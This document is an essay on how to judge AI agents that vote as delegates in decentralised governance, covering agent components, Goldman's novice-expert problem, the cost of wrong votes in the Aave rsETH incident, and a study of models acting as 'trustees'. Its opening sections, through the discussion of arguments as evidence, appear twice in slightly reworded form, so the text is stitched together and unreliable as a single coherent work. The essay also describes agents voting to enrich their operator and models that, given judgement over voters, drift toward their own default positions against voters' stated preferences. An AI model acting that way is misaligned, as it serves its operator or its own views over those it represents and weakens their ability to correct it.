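# Verifying the competence of AI agents acting as delegates in decentralised governance

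## AI delegates and the problem of judging them

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online community whose members vote on decisions. It carries out many of these decisions through programs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. A member's voting power is usually proportional to the number of tokens they hold, and people can buy and sell these tokens. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, likens most DAOs to public companies whose shareholders vote on proposals, except that a blockchain coordinates the vote.

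The treasury of a DAO typically sits in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and that nobody can secretly change. The Ethereum project's guide *What is a DAO?* explains that nobody can spend the money without the group's approval, and that payments go out automatically once a vote passes. This removes the risk of a treasurer stealing the funds, but also removes anyone who might catch a mistake before the money leaves. The first DAO to attract wide attention, a 2016 venture fund named TheDAO, raised $150 million from 11,000 investors. An attacker then exploited a bug in its code and took $50 million, according to Hassan and De Filippi's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2021).

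DAOs have not spread as their promoters hoped, but very large sums can still depend on a single vote. Tally, a company whose website hosted votes for hundreds of organisations, announced in March 2026 that it was closing because it saw no venture-backed business in governance tools for decentralised protocols. The systems it helped to operate once protected more than $80 billion.

### From forum post to execution

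The Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)* describes how a proposal reaches a vote on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. The foundation recommends, but does not require, that an author first post a draft on the community's forum for at least seven days of discussion and then hold a non-binding poll called a "temperature check". The author then submits the formal proposal on the blockchain, which requires an account representing at least one million votable tokens. Three days later, the system records how much voting power each account has, and voting opens.

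To pass, a proposal needs more votes for than against, and it must meet a quorum. "For" and "abstain" votes must together reach 40% of delegated tokens for ordinary proposals, such as grants, or 50% for "constitutional" ones, which change the network's software or founding rules. Both quorums also have a minimum and a maximum number of tokens. Waiting periods follow the vote so that people who dislike the result can withdraw their funds before it takes effect. The minimum times add up as follows.

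| Stage | Constitutional proposal (days) | Ordinary proposal (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature check | 7 | 7 |
| Notice before the vote | 3 | 3 |
| Vote | 14 | 14 |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 | 3 |
| Message to Ethereum | 7 | none |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 | none |
| Total | 42 | 27 |

The forum discussion adds another week, and reaching quorum in the last two days of voting adds two more days. At the end, the payload runs, which is the code or transaction that the vote authorises. Members mostly argue about the text describing the payload, but only the payload moves money or changes software, and a voter who has read one may not understand the other.

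### Why holders lend their votes

Few token holders have time to evaluate proposals. In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, Beccuti and Schneider (2026) give three reasons: evaluating a proposal takes effort, a single holder has little chance of changing the result, and the questions require technical and economic judgment. Many DAOs therefore let holders keep their tokens but lend their voting power to a delegate, who votes with it until the holder takes it back.

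Turnout is low and voting power is concentrated. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, cites work by Cong and colleagues in which participation averaged 6.3% and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2% of voting power. It also cites Messias and colleagues, who analysed more than 370 proposals at Compound and Uniswap, two large financial services on Ethereum, and found that as few as three to five voters could decide most votes.

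Delegation has helped less than one might expect. The political economist Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023, with over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Hall reports in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* that holders had delegated only about 17% of voting power, and that delegates voted on just 33% of proposals on average. Holders who delegated so they could stop worrying about votes therefore usually had no vote cast for them.

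An AI delegate votes using a language model together with its instructions, data and tools. It is an obvious remedy for missed votes, because software can process every proposal and vote before every deadline. Low turnout is easy to see and fix, but fixing it does not show whether the extra votes are any good.

### What an AI delegate is made of

Capponi and colleagues (2025) note in *DAO-AI* that several communities are already experimenting with such agents. The designs in use or under discussion differ mainly in whose judgment the agent is meant to stand in for. A shared agent, run by an operator (the person or firm that builds and maintains it), accepts delegations from any member and votes on behalf of everyone who delegates to it. The DeGov Agent, described in DeGov's *Agent Delegate* (2025), works this way. An agent with a declared bias votes for a stated cause, so token holders can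 choose an agent whose cause they share, as in Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance*. A personal agent, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has promoted, learns one holder's views and votes only on that holder's behalf.

AI delegates could hold considerable voting power. Blockful's *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* describes a plan for five biased agents, with token holders choosing the biases of three of them in a contest. Blockful planned to ask the DAO to delegate one million tokens to each agent, enough to submit a formal proposal on Arbitrum. Together, the five agents would have held 5% of the minimum quorum for an ordinary proposal.

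All these agents have roughly the same parts, and a fault in any of them can cause a bad vote. The language model, which people discuss most, may misread a technical claim or make a calculation error, and the operator may replace it with another version without telling anyone.

The instructions give a general-purpose model its particular aims as a delegate. Blockful published the prompt for its public-goods agent at ENS, the DAO behind a naming system for Ethereum accounts. The prompt instructs the model to have "a strong preference toward funding public goods projects" that are open source and useful to the ENS ecosystem, and to assess a project's impact and whom it serves. It contains nothing about price or whether the applicant can deliver, so a model could follow it perfectly and still approve a useful library at ten times a fair cost.

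The data feed determines what information the model receives about a proposal. Blockful says its agent decides from the bias prompt, the DAO's constitution and the proposal. Forum comments are not on that list, so the agent could miss a fatal budget flaw that a forum member has pointed out. DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?* lists proposal content, community comments and poll sentiment as the basis of its agent's reasoning. These additional inputs can alert the agent to the flaw, but they also let enthusiastic commenters, some of them perhaps one person using several accounts, influence its vote.

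Tools are programs the model can call, for instance to look up a price or translate a payload into readable form. A tool that returns last month's price can cause the model to make the wrong choice when it would otherwise have made the right one. The last component is the voting account, with the cryptographic keys that sign the vote. Even if the agent decides on "no", the software may submit "yes" or fail to submit a vote before the deadline.

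These risks add up. If each of the five parts works properly on 98% of proposals and faults occur independently, all five work properly on about 90% of proposals (0.98⁵). At least one part fails on almost one proposal in ten, though a fault will not always change the vote. A holder therefore learns little from seeing a strong model named on an agent's profile page, and needs to examine the whole assembly in the form in which it votes.

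### Competence, loyalty and security

A holder could sensibly ask about an agent's competence, loyalty and security. Competence here means the ability to reach well-founded votes on a stated class of proposals, reliably and for relevant reasons. Loyalty concerns whose ends the votes serve. The principal (the holder or community for whom the delegate votes) may want low risk or generous grants, and a loyal delegate pursues those aims rather than the operator's. Security concerns who can make the account vote and how much damage a thief or a faulty program could do with it.

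An AI delegate can easily be competent without being loyal to the token holder, or the reverse. One agent may work out exactly how a proposal would enrich its operator and vote for it for that reason. Another may faithfully try to follow the holder's cautious preferences but misread which setting is the cautious one.

Products in this area tend to address one of these problems but are presented as if they addressed all of them. DRepTalk's *Find a Cardano DRep who votes like you* is a quiz for holders on Cardano, a blockchain whose delegates are called DReps. The holder answers ten questions that the community has already voted on and sees which of 75 delegates voted the same way. DRepTalk calls this comparison "the most reliable way to choose a DRep". It seems a sensible way to find a delegate with similar preferences, but it is less suited to finding a competent one, because a holder who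 misunderstood four of the ten proposals will be matched with delegates who misunderstood the same four.

HackQuest's *Regent*, a hackathon project, lets a holder give an AI agent permission only to vote on one board. The holder sets a maximum number of votes and an expiry date, and can revoke the permission with a single action. This is good security practice because it limits how many bad votes an agent can cast, though it doesn't affect how bad those votes are.

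Even a well-paid delegate can know the right answer and have no reason to vote for it. Beccuti and Schneider model delegates who must first spend effort to become informed and then decide whether to vote "sincerely", meaning for the option they believe is more likely to be correct. They prove that when one option looks more likely to be correct from the outset, no payment rule makes sincere voting strictly the best choice at every positive level of effort.

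Popularity is also a poor guide to competence. Hall found that more active delegates attract more tokens, so holders are using some information. But *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that delegates with early support or high visibility tend to gather more votes whether or not their views match those of the people delegating. DeGov's platform always lists its own agent first among the delegates, which may be enough to explain any large following the agent gains.

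### The novice's problem

People who cannot evaluate a proposal themselves need a way to tell who can. Plato's *Charmides* already raises this problem when it asks whether a layman can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. The modern treatment that best fits DAOs is *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), which considers a novice facing two putative experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none worth relying on, and no time to become an expert before having to choose. Most token holders are in this position whenever two delegates disagree about a software upgrade.

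Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. A real expert has a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Doing better than a badly misinformed public is not enough. He also distinguishes a field's primary questions from its secondary ones, which concern the state of the evidence and what prominent people think of it. An AI delegate that accurately summarises a 200-post forum thread about an upgrade has shown a grasp of secondary questions, but the summary may not help answer the primary question of whether the upgrade is safe.

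Goldman then lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess them (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five apply to some extent to an AI delegate, but they should be weighted differently than for a human expert.

Arguments are the evidence an AI delegate can supply most easily, since it can publish a written rationale with every vote. Goldman points out that many of an argument's premises are "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check them. A novice can still learn something by watching a debate. If one side answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some indication of who knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.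 I would be tempted to ignore smoothness altogether when judging a language model, since it can easily write polished prose to justify a good or bad vote, but readers instinctively count it as evidence.

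## AI delegates and the problem of judging them

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online community whose members vote on decisions and carry out many of them through programs on a blockchain, a public record shared by many computers. A member's voting power is usually proportional to the number of tokens they hold, and these tokens can be bought and sold. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, compares most DAOs to public companies whose shareholders vote on proposals, except that a blockchain coordinates the vote.

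The treasury of a DAO typically sits in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and that nobody can change without others noticing. The Ethereum project's guide *What is a DAO?* explains that nobody can spend the money without the group's approval, and that payments go out automatically once a vote passes. This removes the risk that a treasurer steals the funds, but it also removes anyone who might catch a mistake before the money leaves. The first DAO to attract wide attention, a 2016 venture fund called TheDAO, drew 11,000 investors and $150 million. An attacker then exploited a bug in its code and took $50 million, according to Hassan and De Filippi's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2021).

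DAOs have not spread as widely as their promoters hoped, but a single vote can still affect a great deal of money. Tally, whose website hosted votes for hundreds of organisations, announced in March 2026 that it was closing because it did not think governance tools for decentralised protocols could currently support a venture-backed business. The systems it helped to operate had at one point protected more than $80 billion.

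### From forum post to execution

The Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)* sets out the rules for proposals on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. The foundation recommends, but does not require, that an author first post a draft on the community's forum for at least seven days of discussion, followed by a non-binding poll called a "temperature check". The author then submits the formal proposal on the blockchain, which requires an account representing at least one million votable tokens. Three days later, the system records how much voting power each account has, and voting opens.

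To pass, a proposal needs more votes for than against. "For" and "abstain" votes must also together reach a quorum of 40% of delegated tokens for ordinary proposals, such as grants, or 50% for "constitutional" ones, which change the network's software or its founding rules. Each quorum has a floor and a ceiling; the floor for ordinary proposals is 100 million tokens. Waiting periods then give people who dislike the result time to withdraw their funds before it takes effect. The minimum times add up as follows.

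| Stage | Constitutional proposal (days) | Ordinary proposal (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature check | 7 | 7 |
| Notice before the vote | 3 | 3 |
| Vote | 14 | 14 |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 | 3 |
| Message to Ethereum | 7 | none |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 | none |
| Total | 42 | 27 |

The forum discussion adds another week, and reaching quorum in the last two days of voting adds two more days. The last step is to run the payload, which is the code or transaction that the vote authorises. Members mostly argue about the text describing the payload, but only the payload moves money or changes software, and a voter who has read one may not understand the other.

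### Why holders lend their votes

Few token holders have time to evaluate governance proposals. In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, Beccuti and Schneider (2026) explain that evaluating a proposal takes effort and requires technical and economic judgment, while a single holder may have little chance of changing the result. Many DAOs therefore let a holder keep their tokens and lend the voting power to a delegate, who votes with it until the holder takes it back.

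Turnout in decentralised governance is low. *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains by Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), cites work by Cong and colleagues in which participation averaged 6.3% and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2% of voting power. It also cites Messias and colleagues, who analysed more than 370 proposals at Compound and Uniswap, two financial services on Ethereum, and found that as few as three to five voters could decide most votes.

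Delegation has helped less than one might expect. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, the political economist Andrew Hall reports on a study he conducted with Sho Miyazaki of 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023, with over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Holders had delegated only about 17% of voting power, and delegates voted on just 33% of proposals on average, so delegating often left a holder's votes unused.

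An AI delegate uses a language model, together with its instructions, data and tools, to decide how to vote. It is an obvious remedy for missed votes, because software can process every proposal and vote before every deadline. However, the quality of the extra votes is much harder to judge than attendance.

### What an AI delegate is made of

Capponi and colleagues (2025) note in *DAO-AI* that several communities are already experimenting with such agents. The designs in use or under discussion differ mainly in whose judgment the agent is supposed to stand in for. A shared agent, run by an operator (the person or firm that builds and maintains it), takes delegations from any member and votes on behalf of them all, as does the DeGov Agent in DeGov's *Agent Delegate* (2025). An agent with a declared bias votes for a stated cause, so holders can choose an agent whose cause they share, as in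 Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance*. A personal agent, an idea that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has promoted, learns one holder's views and votes on behalf of that holder alone.

The voting power given to AI delegates can be substantial. In *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, Blockful planned to create five biased agents and ask the DAO to delegate one million tokens to each. Token holders would choose the biases of three of the agents in a contest. One million tokens is also the threshold for submitting a formal proposal on Arbitrum. Together, the five million tokens would have been a twentieth of the lowest possible quorum for an ordinary proposal.

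All these agents have roughly the same parts, and a fault in any of them can lead to a bad vote. The language model, which gets the most attention, may misread a technical claim or make a calculation error, and the operator may replace it with another version without telling anyone.

The instructions give a general-purpose model its goals as a delegate. Blockful published the prompt for its public-goods agent at ENS, the DAO behind a naming system for Ethereum accounts. The prompt calls for "a strong preference toward funding public goods projects" that are open source and benefit the ENS ecosystem, and tells the agent to assess a project's impact and whom it serves. It doesn't mention price or whether the applicant can deliver. A model could follow it perfectly and still approve useful software at ten times a fair price.

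An AI delegate can consider only the information it is given. Blockful says its agent decides from the bias prompt, the DAO's constitution and the proposal. Forum comments are not on that list, so the agent may not receive a member's objection that the budget has a fatal flaw. DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?* lists proposal content, community comments and poll sentiment as the basis of its agent's reasoning. With comments included, the agent can take the objection into account, but a crowd of enthusiastic commenters, some of whom may be one person using several accounts, can also influence the vote.

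Tools are programs the model can call, for instance to look up a price or translate a payload into readable form. A tool that returns last month's price can lead the model to cast the wrong vote when it would otherwise have got it right. The delegate also has a voting account, with the cryptographic keys that sign the vote. The software may submit "yes" when the model's output is "no", or submit nothing before the deadline.

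These risks accumulate. If each of the five parts works properly on 98% of proposals, and faults occur independently, all five work together on 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of proposals. Something goes wrong on almost one proposal in ten, although a fault will not always change the vote. A holder can therefore learn little from the name of a strong model on an agent's profile page. An assessment needs to cover the whole assembly, in the form in which it votes.

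### Competence, loyalty and security

Competence is the ability to reach well-founded votes on a stated class of proposals, reliably and for relevant reasons. Loyalty means voting to serve the aims of the principal, the holder or community on whose behalf the delegate votes, rather than the operator's. The principal may want low risk, for example, or generous grants. Security concerns who can make the delegate's account vote and how much damage a thief or a faulty program could do with it.

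An AI delegate needs both competence and loyalty to the token holder it represents, and it can easily have one without the other. One agent may correctly work out how a proposal would enrich its operator and vote for it for that reason. Another may try to follow the holder's cautious preferences but misjudge which setting is the cautious one.

Existing tools tend to address only one of these problems. DRepTalk's *Find a Cardano DRep who votes like you* is a quiz for holders on Cardano, a blockchain whose delegates are called DReps. The holder answers ten questions that DReps have already voted on and sees which of 75 delegates voted the same way. The site recommends this comparison as "the most reliable way to choose a DRep". It seems a sensible way to find a delegate with similar preferences, but not a competent one, because a holder who misunderstood four of the ten proposals will match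 best with delegates who misunderstood the same four.

HackQuest's *Regent*, a hackathon project, lets a holder give an AI agent permission only to vote on one board. The holder sets a maximum number of votes and an expiry date, and can revoke the permission with a single action. This is good security practice, and it limits how many bad votes an agent can cast, but it doesn't affect how bad those votes are.

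Paying human delegates does not guarantee that they will vote for the option they think is right, either. Beccuti and Schneider model delegates who care only about payment and effort, and who must first become informed and then decide whether to vote "sincerely", for the option they believe more likely to be correct. They prove that when one option looks likelier from the outset, no payment rule makes sincere voting strictly the best choice at every positive level of effort. A rule that rewards only members of a large winning majority does better under some conditions, but delegates may still vote insincerely.

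Popularity is also a poor guide to competence. Hall found that more active delegates attract more tokens, so holders are using some information. But according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), delegates with early support or high visibility tend to gather further votes whether or not their views match those of the people delegating. DeGov's platform always lists its own agent first among the delegates, and that placement alone may explain any large following the agent gains.

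### The novice's problem

How can people who cannot evaluate a proposal themselves tell who can? Plato's *Charmides* discusses a version of this problem, whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. The modern treatment that best fits DAOs is *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), which describes a novice faced with two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none worth relying on, and cannot become an expert before having to choose. Many token holders are in this position when two delegates disagree about a software upgrade.

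Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. A real expert has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Doing better than a badly misinformed public is not enough. He also distinguishes a field's primary questions from its secondary ones, which concern the state of the evidence and what prominent people think of it. An AI delegate that accurately summarises a long forum thread about an upgrade has shown a grasp of secondary questions, but the summary may not help answer the primary question of whether the upgrade is safe.

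Goldman then lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess them (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five apply to some extent to an AI delegate, but their relative importance differs from the human case.

An AI delegate can publish a written rationale with every vote, so arguments are the evidence it supplies most freely. Goldman notes that many of the premises in arguments are "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check them. But if one side in a debate answers every objection and the other answers none, the novice has some indication of who knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them. For a language model, smoothness is probably no evidence of competence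 at all, since the model can easily produce polished prose whatever the quality of its vote.

Agreement looks weightier, and Goldman shows when it is not. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a proposal is sound, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two delegates' endorsements of it. The strength of the combined evidence is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

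The left-hand fraction measures how strongly *X*'s endorsement alone supports the proposal being sound. The right-hand fraction compares how often *Y* joins *X* when the proposal is sound with how often *Y* does so when it is unsound. Suppose each delegate endorses 80% of sound proposals and 40% of unsound ones, and the novice starts at even odds. One endorsement raises the probability that the proposal is sound to 67%, and an independent second endorsement raises it to 80%. But if *Y* follows *X* equally often in both cases, the right-hand fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 67%, however many such followers endorse the proposal. Goldman calls *Y* a "non-discriminating reflector". Human gurus have followers like this, and AI delegates can end up in the same position without anyone intending it. Two agents with different names and operators may run on the same model. An agent that takes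 in poll sentiment may also partly reflect the voters whose judgment it was meant to improve on.

Credentials can go out of date more easily for AI agents than for people, because an operator can change an agent's model or instructions overnight and keep its name. But agents are easier to examine. An assessor can put hundreds of questions to an agent in an afternoon and, if the operator allows it, read its instructions.

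Checking an AI delegate for conflicts of interest also means looking at its operator. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI delegate draws no salary, but its operator may hold tokens or want a contract from the DAO. If the agent's prompt is published, some of the resulting bias is easier to inspect than a person's motives. But the prompt does not show biases that the model acquired in training, which every agent built on that model may share. This looks like the problem Goldman described of a bias common to a whole field, which he thought especially hard for outsiders to detect.

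Goldman considers track records perhaps the novice's best source of evidence about experts. He argues that novices can check some answers they could not have worked out themselves, because a question that only experts can answer at one time may be open to everyone later. Few people can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. The same is true of some DAO questions. Only a specialist may be able to predict whether a new lending rule will cause losses, but any member can read the accounts six months later.

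Goldman adds that a good record is most informative when lucky guesses are unlikely, as when a doctor picks the right drug out of thousands. Votes are usually yes or no, so guesses are often right. A delegate who tosses a coin on ten proposals has about a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more right, so about four out of 75 such delegates would be expected to do that well by luck.

The remedy is more trials, and this is where an AI delegate differs most from Goldman's experts. Goldman points out that a juror cannot go and collect the past results of expert witnesses, but a DAO can produce an agent's results on demand. It can test the agent on thousands of old or invented proposals, starting each run with no memory of the last. It can also repeat a single proposal a thousand times, and a member with no expertise can notice if the agent's answer changes between "yes" and "no".

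Running an agent a thousand times on one proposal measures its consistency but not its judgement, since it could approve a ruinous upgrade in 990 of those runs. Testing it on old proposals raises a different problem, because the model's training data may include their outcomes. Someone also has to decide whether each vote was right. The accounts may show whether a lending rule worked, but members may disagree about whether a grant to a community newsletter was worth the money just as much a year later as on the day they voted.

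## Deciding which votes the agent must get right, and what counts as right

A DAO can test whether an agent votes correctly on loan limits nine times in ten, but it first has to write a competence specification that defines which proposals count, what information the agent will have, and what makes a vote correct. Whether an agent "understands governance" is too broad to test, because the phrase covers everything from reading code to guessing whether an event organiser will finish the job.

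### Sorting proposals by the knowledge they need

DAOs already sort proposals, though usually to decide how many votes each needs. Cardano has seven types of governance action. The riskiest is a hard fork, an upgrade incompatible with the old software, which faces high approval thresholds and a possible veto by network operators, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026). But another type, the parameter change, covers about 30 settings, including block size, fees and the voting thresholds themselves, and an agent could judge fees well but not block size. *Fairness in Token Delegation* sorts proposals into 11 categories and *DAO-AI* into ten, mostly by subject. Grouping proposals that need the same knowledge is more useful for testing competence, and five classes are probably enough to start with.

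| Class | What the agent must be able to judge | Cost of a wrong yes | Cost of a wrong no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury grants | Usefulness, fair price, the team's ability | Up to the whole grant | Useful work never happens |
| Lending-risk parameters | Prices, liquidity and borrowers under stress | Loans that the collateral no longer covers | Lost interest and departing borrowers |
| Code upgrades | What the payload actually does | Stolen or frozen funds | A known bug stays in place |
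| Incentive schemes | Who will respond, and whether they will stay | Payments to people who leave when the rewards stop | Users go to a rival |
| Rule changes | Who gains power and how they could abuse it | A small group takes control and blocks any repair | A broken process continues |

Code upgrades need particular care because a proposal's description may not match what it executes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) is about attacks that exploit this difference. An agent that reads only the description cannot catch them.

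The two kinds of error rarely cost the same, and their ratio determines how sure an agent should be before voting yes. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is sound, *C*<sub>Y</sub> the cost of a wrong yes and *C*<sub>N</sub> the cost of a wrong no. A yes has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_Y}{C_Y + C_N}$$

One real example comes from Aave, a large lending service governed by a DAO. *Add WETH to the rsETH LST E-Mode on Aave Core Instance* (ACI, 2025) proposed letting people borrow ETH, Ethereum's currency, against rsETH, a token that an organisation called Kelp issues to represent ETH locked up to earn rewards. Borrowers could take out up to 93% of their collateral's value. One supporter estimated that leaving so much of Aave's ETH unlent was costing about $10.8 million a year.

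Aave adopted the change. About three months later it suffered a serious loss, as an angry member pointed out in *rsETH incident* (2026). An attacker forged a message to the bridge that moves rsETH between blockchains, and the bridge released 116,500 tokens that should have stayed locked. The attacker deposited most of them on Aave and borrowed about $193 million against them. Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* estimated total bad debt (loans the collateral no longer covered) at between $123.7 million and $230.1 million. In the lower estimate, $91.8 million of the bad debt was ETH lent in the market that the proposal had changed.

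If a wrong yes cost $91.8 million and a wrong no cost $10.8 million, then before voting yes an agent should have been about 89% sure that no such loss would occur within a year (91.8 ÷ 102.6). This threshold is only a rough guide. A no vote might not have prevented the whole loss, since rsETH holders could already borrow other assets. But the calculation also leaves out the panic that followed, in which depositors withdrew around $10 billion in three days, according to Chaos Labs, a risk firm that had worked for Aave. A DAO that could not survive a large loss should demand more certainty than the formula gives.

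### Four standards for a right vote

A test also needs a standard for which vote counts as right. The obvious candidates are the outcome the community reached, the vote the principal would have cast, the judgement of qualified reviewers, and later results. The right vote on a proposal can depend on which standard is used.

The outcome of the community's vote is the easiest standard to apply, because DAOs publish it for every past vote. It also has some authority on questions such as how much to spend on conferences, where the members' decision is arguably what makes an amount right. But a vote can't make a bridge safe. Under this standard, a no vote on the rsETH proposal would have counted as wrong, even if the agent cast it because one forged message could undermine the collateral.

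The outcome of a vote may also partly repeat the reviewers' opinions. In *Areta Delegate Platform*, Areta gave the support of both of the DAO's risk providers as one reason for voting yes on a change to another Aave loan limit. When more delegates vote this way, the outcome adds less information to the reviews, as with the followers Goldman described.

The principal's own vote is the best standard for questions of taste and risk appetite, since no expert can tell a holder how much risk to want. An assessor can ask a holder to vote on some new proposals, hide those votes from the agent, and check whether it predicts them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) similarly uses data from an online experiment in Brazil to examine whether personalised models can predict people's views on policies they have not yet evaluated.

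Like DRepTalk's quiz, this standard misleads when the principal is mistaken. It also depends on how the principal is asked for their views. Low and Duys built Habermolt, a platform where agents interview people and then deliberate on their behalf. Their paper, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, gives the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards the ban after answering a question about children's mental health, but against it after one about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. A token holder could similarly seem bold after a question about returns and cautious after one about losing their deposit.

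Qualified reviewers can check technical claims that most holders cannot, and they can do so before anyone knows the result, so luck doesn't affect their judgement. Two risk firms, LlamaRisk and Chaos Labs, reviewed and supported the rsETH proposal. Chaos Labs observed that rsETH had not traded more than 0.4% below ETH in the previous year. Aave would start selling a borrower's collateral once the loan reached 95% of the collateral's value, so somebody who had borrowed the maximum of 93% could withstand a fall of 1 − 93/95, or about 2.1%. Judged by the previous year's prices, that was a wide margin.

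After the attack, Chaos Labs said its work had covered market and liquidity risk and "did not evaluate the security posture of Kelp's cross-chain bridge". The service providers calculated that spreading the loss evenly would cut the value of rsETH by about 15%, far outside anything in its price history. Reviewers' judgement is a poor standard when the right vote depends on something none of them was assigned to check. A specification that relies on reviewers should therefore list the subjects their reviews must cover.

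Later results are closest to what members ultimately care about, and any member can check them. But they can depend on decisions that another organisation makes after the vote, and those decisions can make the same vote look disastrous or harmless. The market affected by the proposal faced that $91.8 million shortfall if Kelp spread the loss across all rsETH, but no bad debt if Kelp confined the loss to rsETH on other blockchains.

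The score given to the vote also depends on when it is assessed. Several organisations later joined a rescue effort, and The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* describes how Arbitrum's Security Council voted to freeze funds connected to the attack. AMBCrypto's *Aave restores lending activity as rsETH recovery refills 117K tokens* reports that Aave restored the earlier loan limits for ETH. An assessor would have scored the vote as a catastrophe two days after the attack, but might have scored it as a near miss after the rescue.

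A bad result can also follow from a good decision, so a fair assessment depends on what a careful voter could have found out beforehand. BlockSec says Kelp's bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm messages, although LayerZero, the messaging supplier, recommended using several. Kelp maintains that its setup followed LayerZero's documentation, and OpenZeppelin notes that single-verifier setups remain common. The weakness existed before the attack and people in the field knew about the general risk, so this looks more like a gap in the review than bad luck.

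It seems sensible to judge the agent's votes against principals' preferences on questions of value and independent reviewers' assessments on questions of fact, using later results to check both. The outcomes of community votes are useful mainly as an easy first screen. But many proposals involve both values and facts, so the agent needs to know whose judgement to follow in those cases.

### Mirroring a principal or judging on their behalf

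Political theorists call a representative who votes as constituents would a "delegate", and one who votes according to their own view of constituents' interests a "trustee". DAOs use "delegate" more broadly, so "mirroring" is a clearer name for voting as constituents would. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, telling the electors of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement. The agent in *DAO-AI* is also a trustee, since it is prompted to choose whichever option maximises the organisation's long-term growth. Even when it works as designed, it could vote against the wishes of a holder who wants to preserve the treasury.

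In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model switches between these roles. They used a language model to create 100 fictional American voters with varied backgrounds. They chose ten contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. They worded each topic in two opposite ways. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Newer models have since replaced all four.

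In the mirroring condition, a model predicted how each voter would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored how good a yes and a no would be for that voter, from 0 to 100, over different periods. One version used a short-term score *S* and a long-term score *L*, combined with a weight *w* on the short term:

$$U = wS + (1-w)L$$

The trustee votes for the option with the higher *U*. For example, Claude scored universal healthcare for Maria, a fictional Republican who cares for her elderly parents. A yes vote got 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote got 75 and 50. The yes total is 70 − 15*w* and the no total is 50 + 25*w*, so the trustee votes yes whenever *w* is below one half. Whoever sets *w* can decide her vote without changing any facts about her or the policy. The mirroring version predicted that Maria would vote no.

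The researchers also asked each model for its own default vote, with no voter profile. On contested topics, a trustee instruction weighted towards the long term moved votes closer to that default. Agreement with it rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. Across the four models, average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Most of the movement came from profiles that initially disagreed with the default. Republican profiles' agreement with it rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while Democratic profiles' agreement fell from 92% to 86%.

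The trustee instruction often did better on topics where experts agreed. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and agreement with experts across the five topics increased by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku. But the models' defaults almost always matched the expert position on these topics, so it is hard to tell whether the models were reasoning better about voters' interests or moving towards their defaults again.

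GPT-4o mini became less aligned with experts on average. As a trustee, it supported allowing genetically modified food for every profile and also supported banning it for 97% of them. Claude Haiku supported allowing it for 100% of profiles and banning it for 86%. Both models seem to have found benefits in whatever the question proposed, which may explain GPT-4o mini's drop in alignment. This fault matters to a DAO because a yes vote usually spends money or changes something.

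The voters were fictional, so the study can't show whether real people would accept a trustee's decisions or benefit from them. It suggests that a DAO should ask an agent for its default vote before giving it a principal's preferences, and then check how far its votes move back towards that default. Fulay and colleagues argue that developers should tell users when a system is acting as a trustee. A reasonable compromise for a DAO is to let holders set the goals and the acceptable risk, and let the agent judge which vote serves them. Holders would still need to be able to correct the agent because, as Low and Duys acknowledge, learning what somebody would prefer falls well short of having a mandate to act for them.

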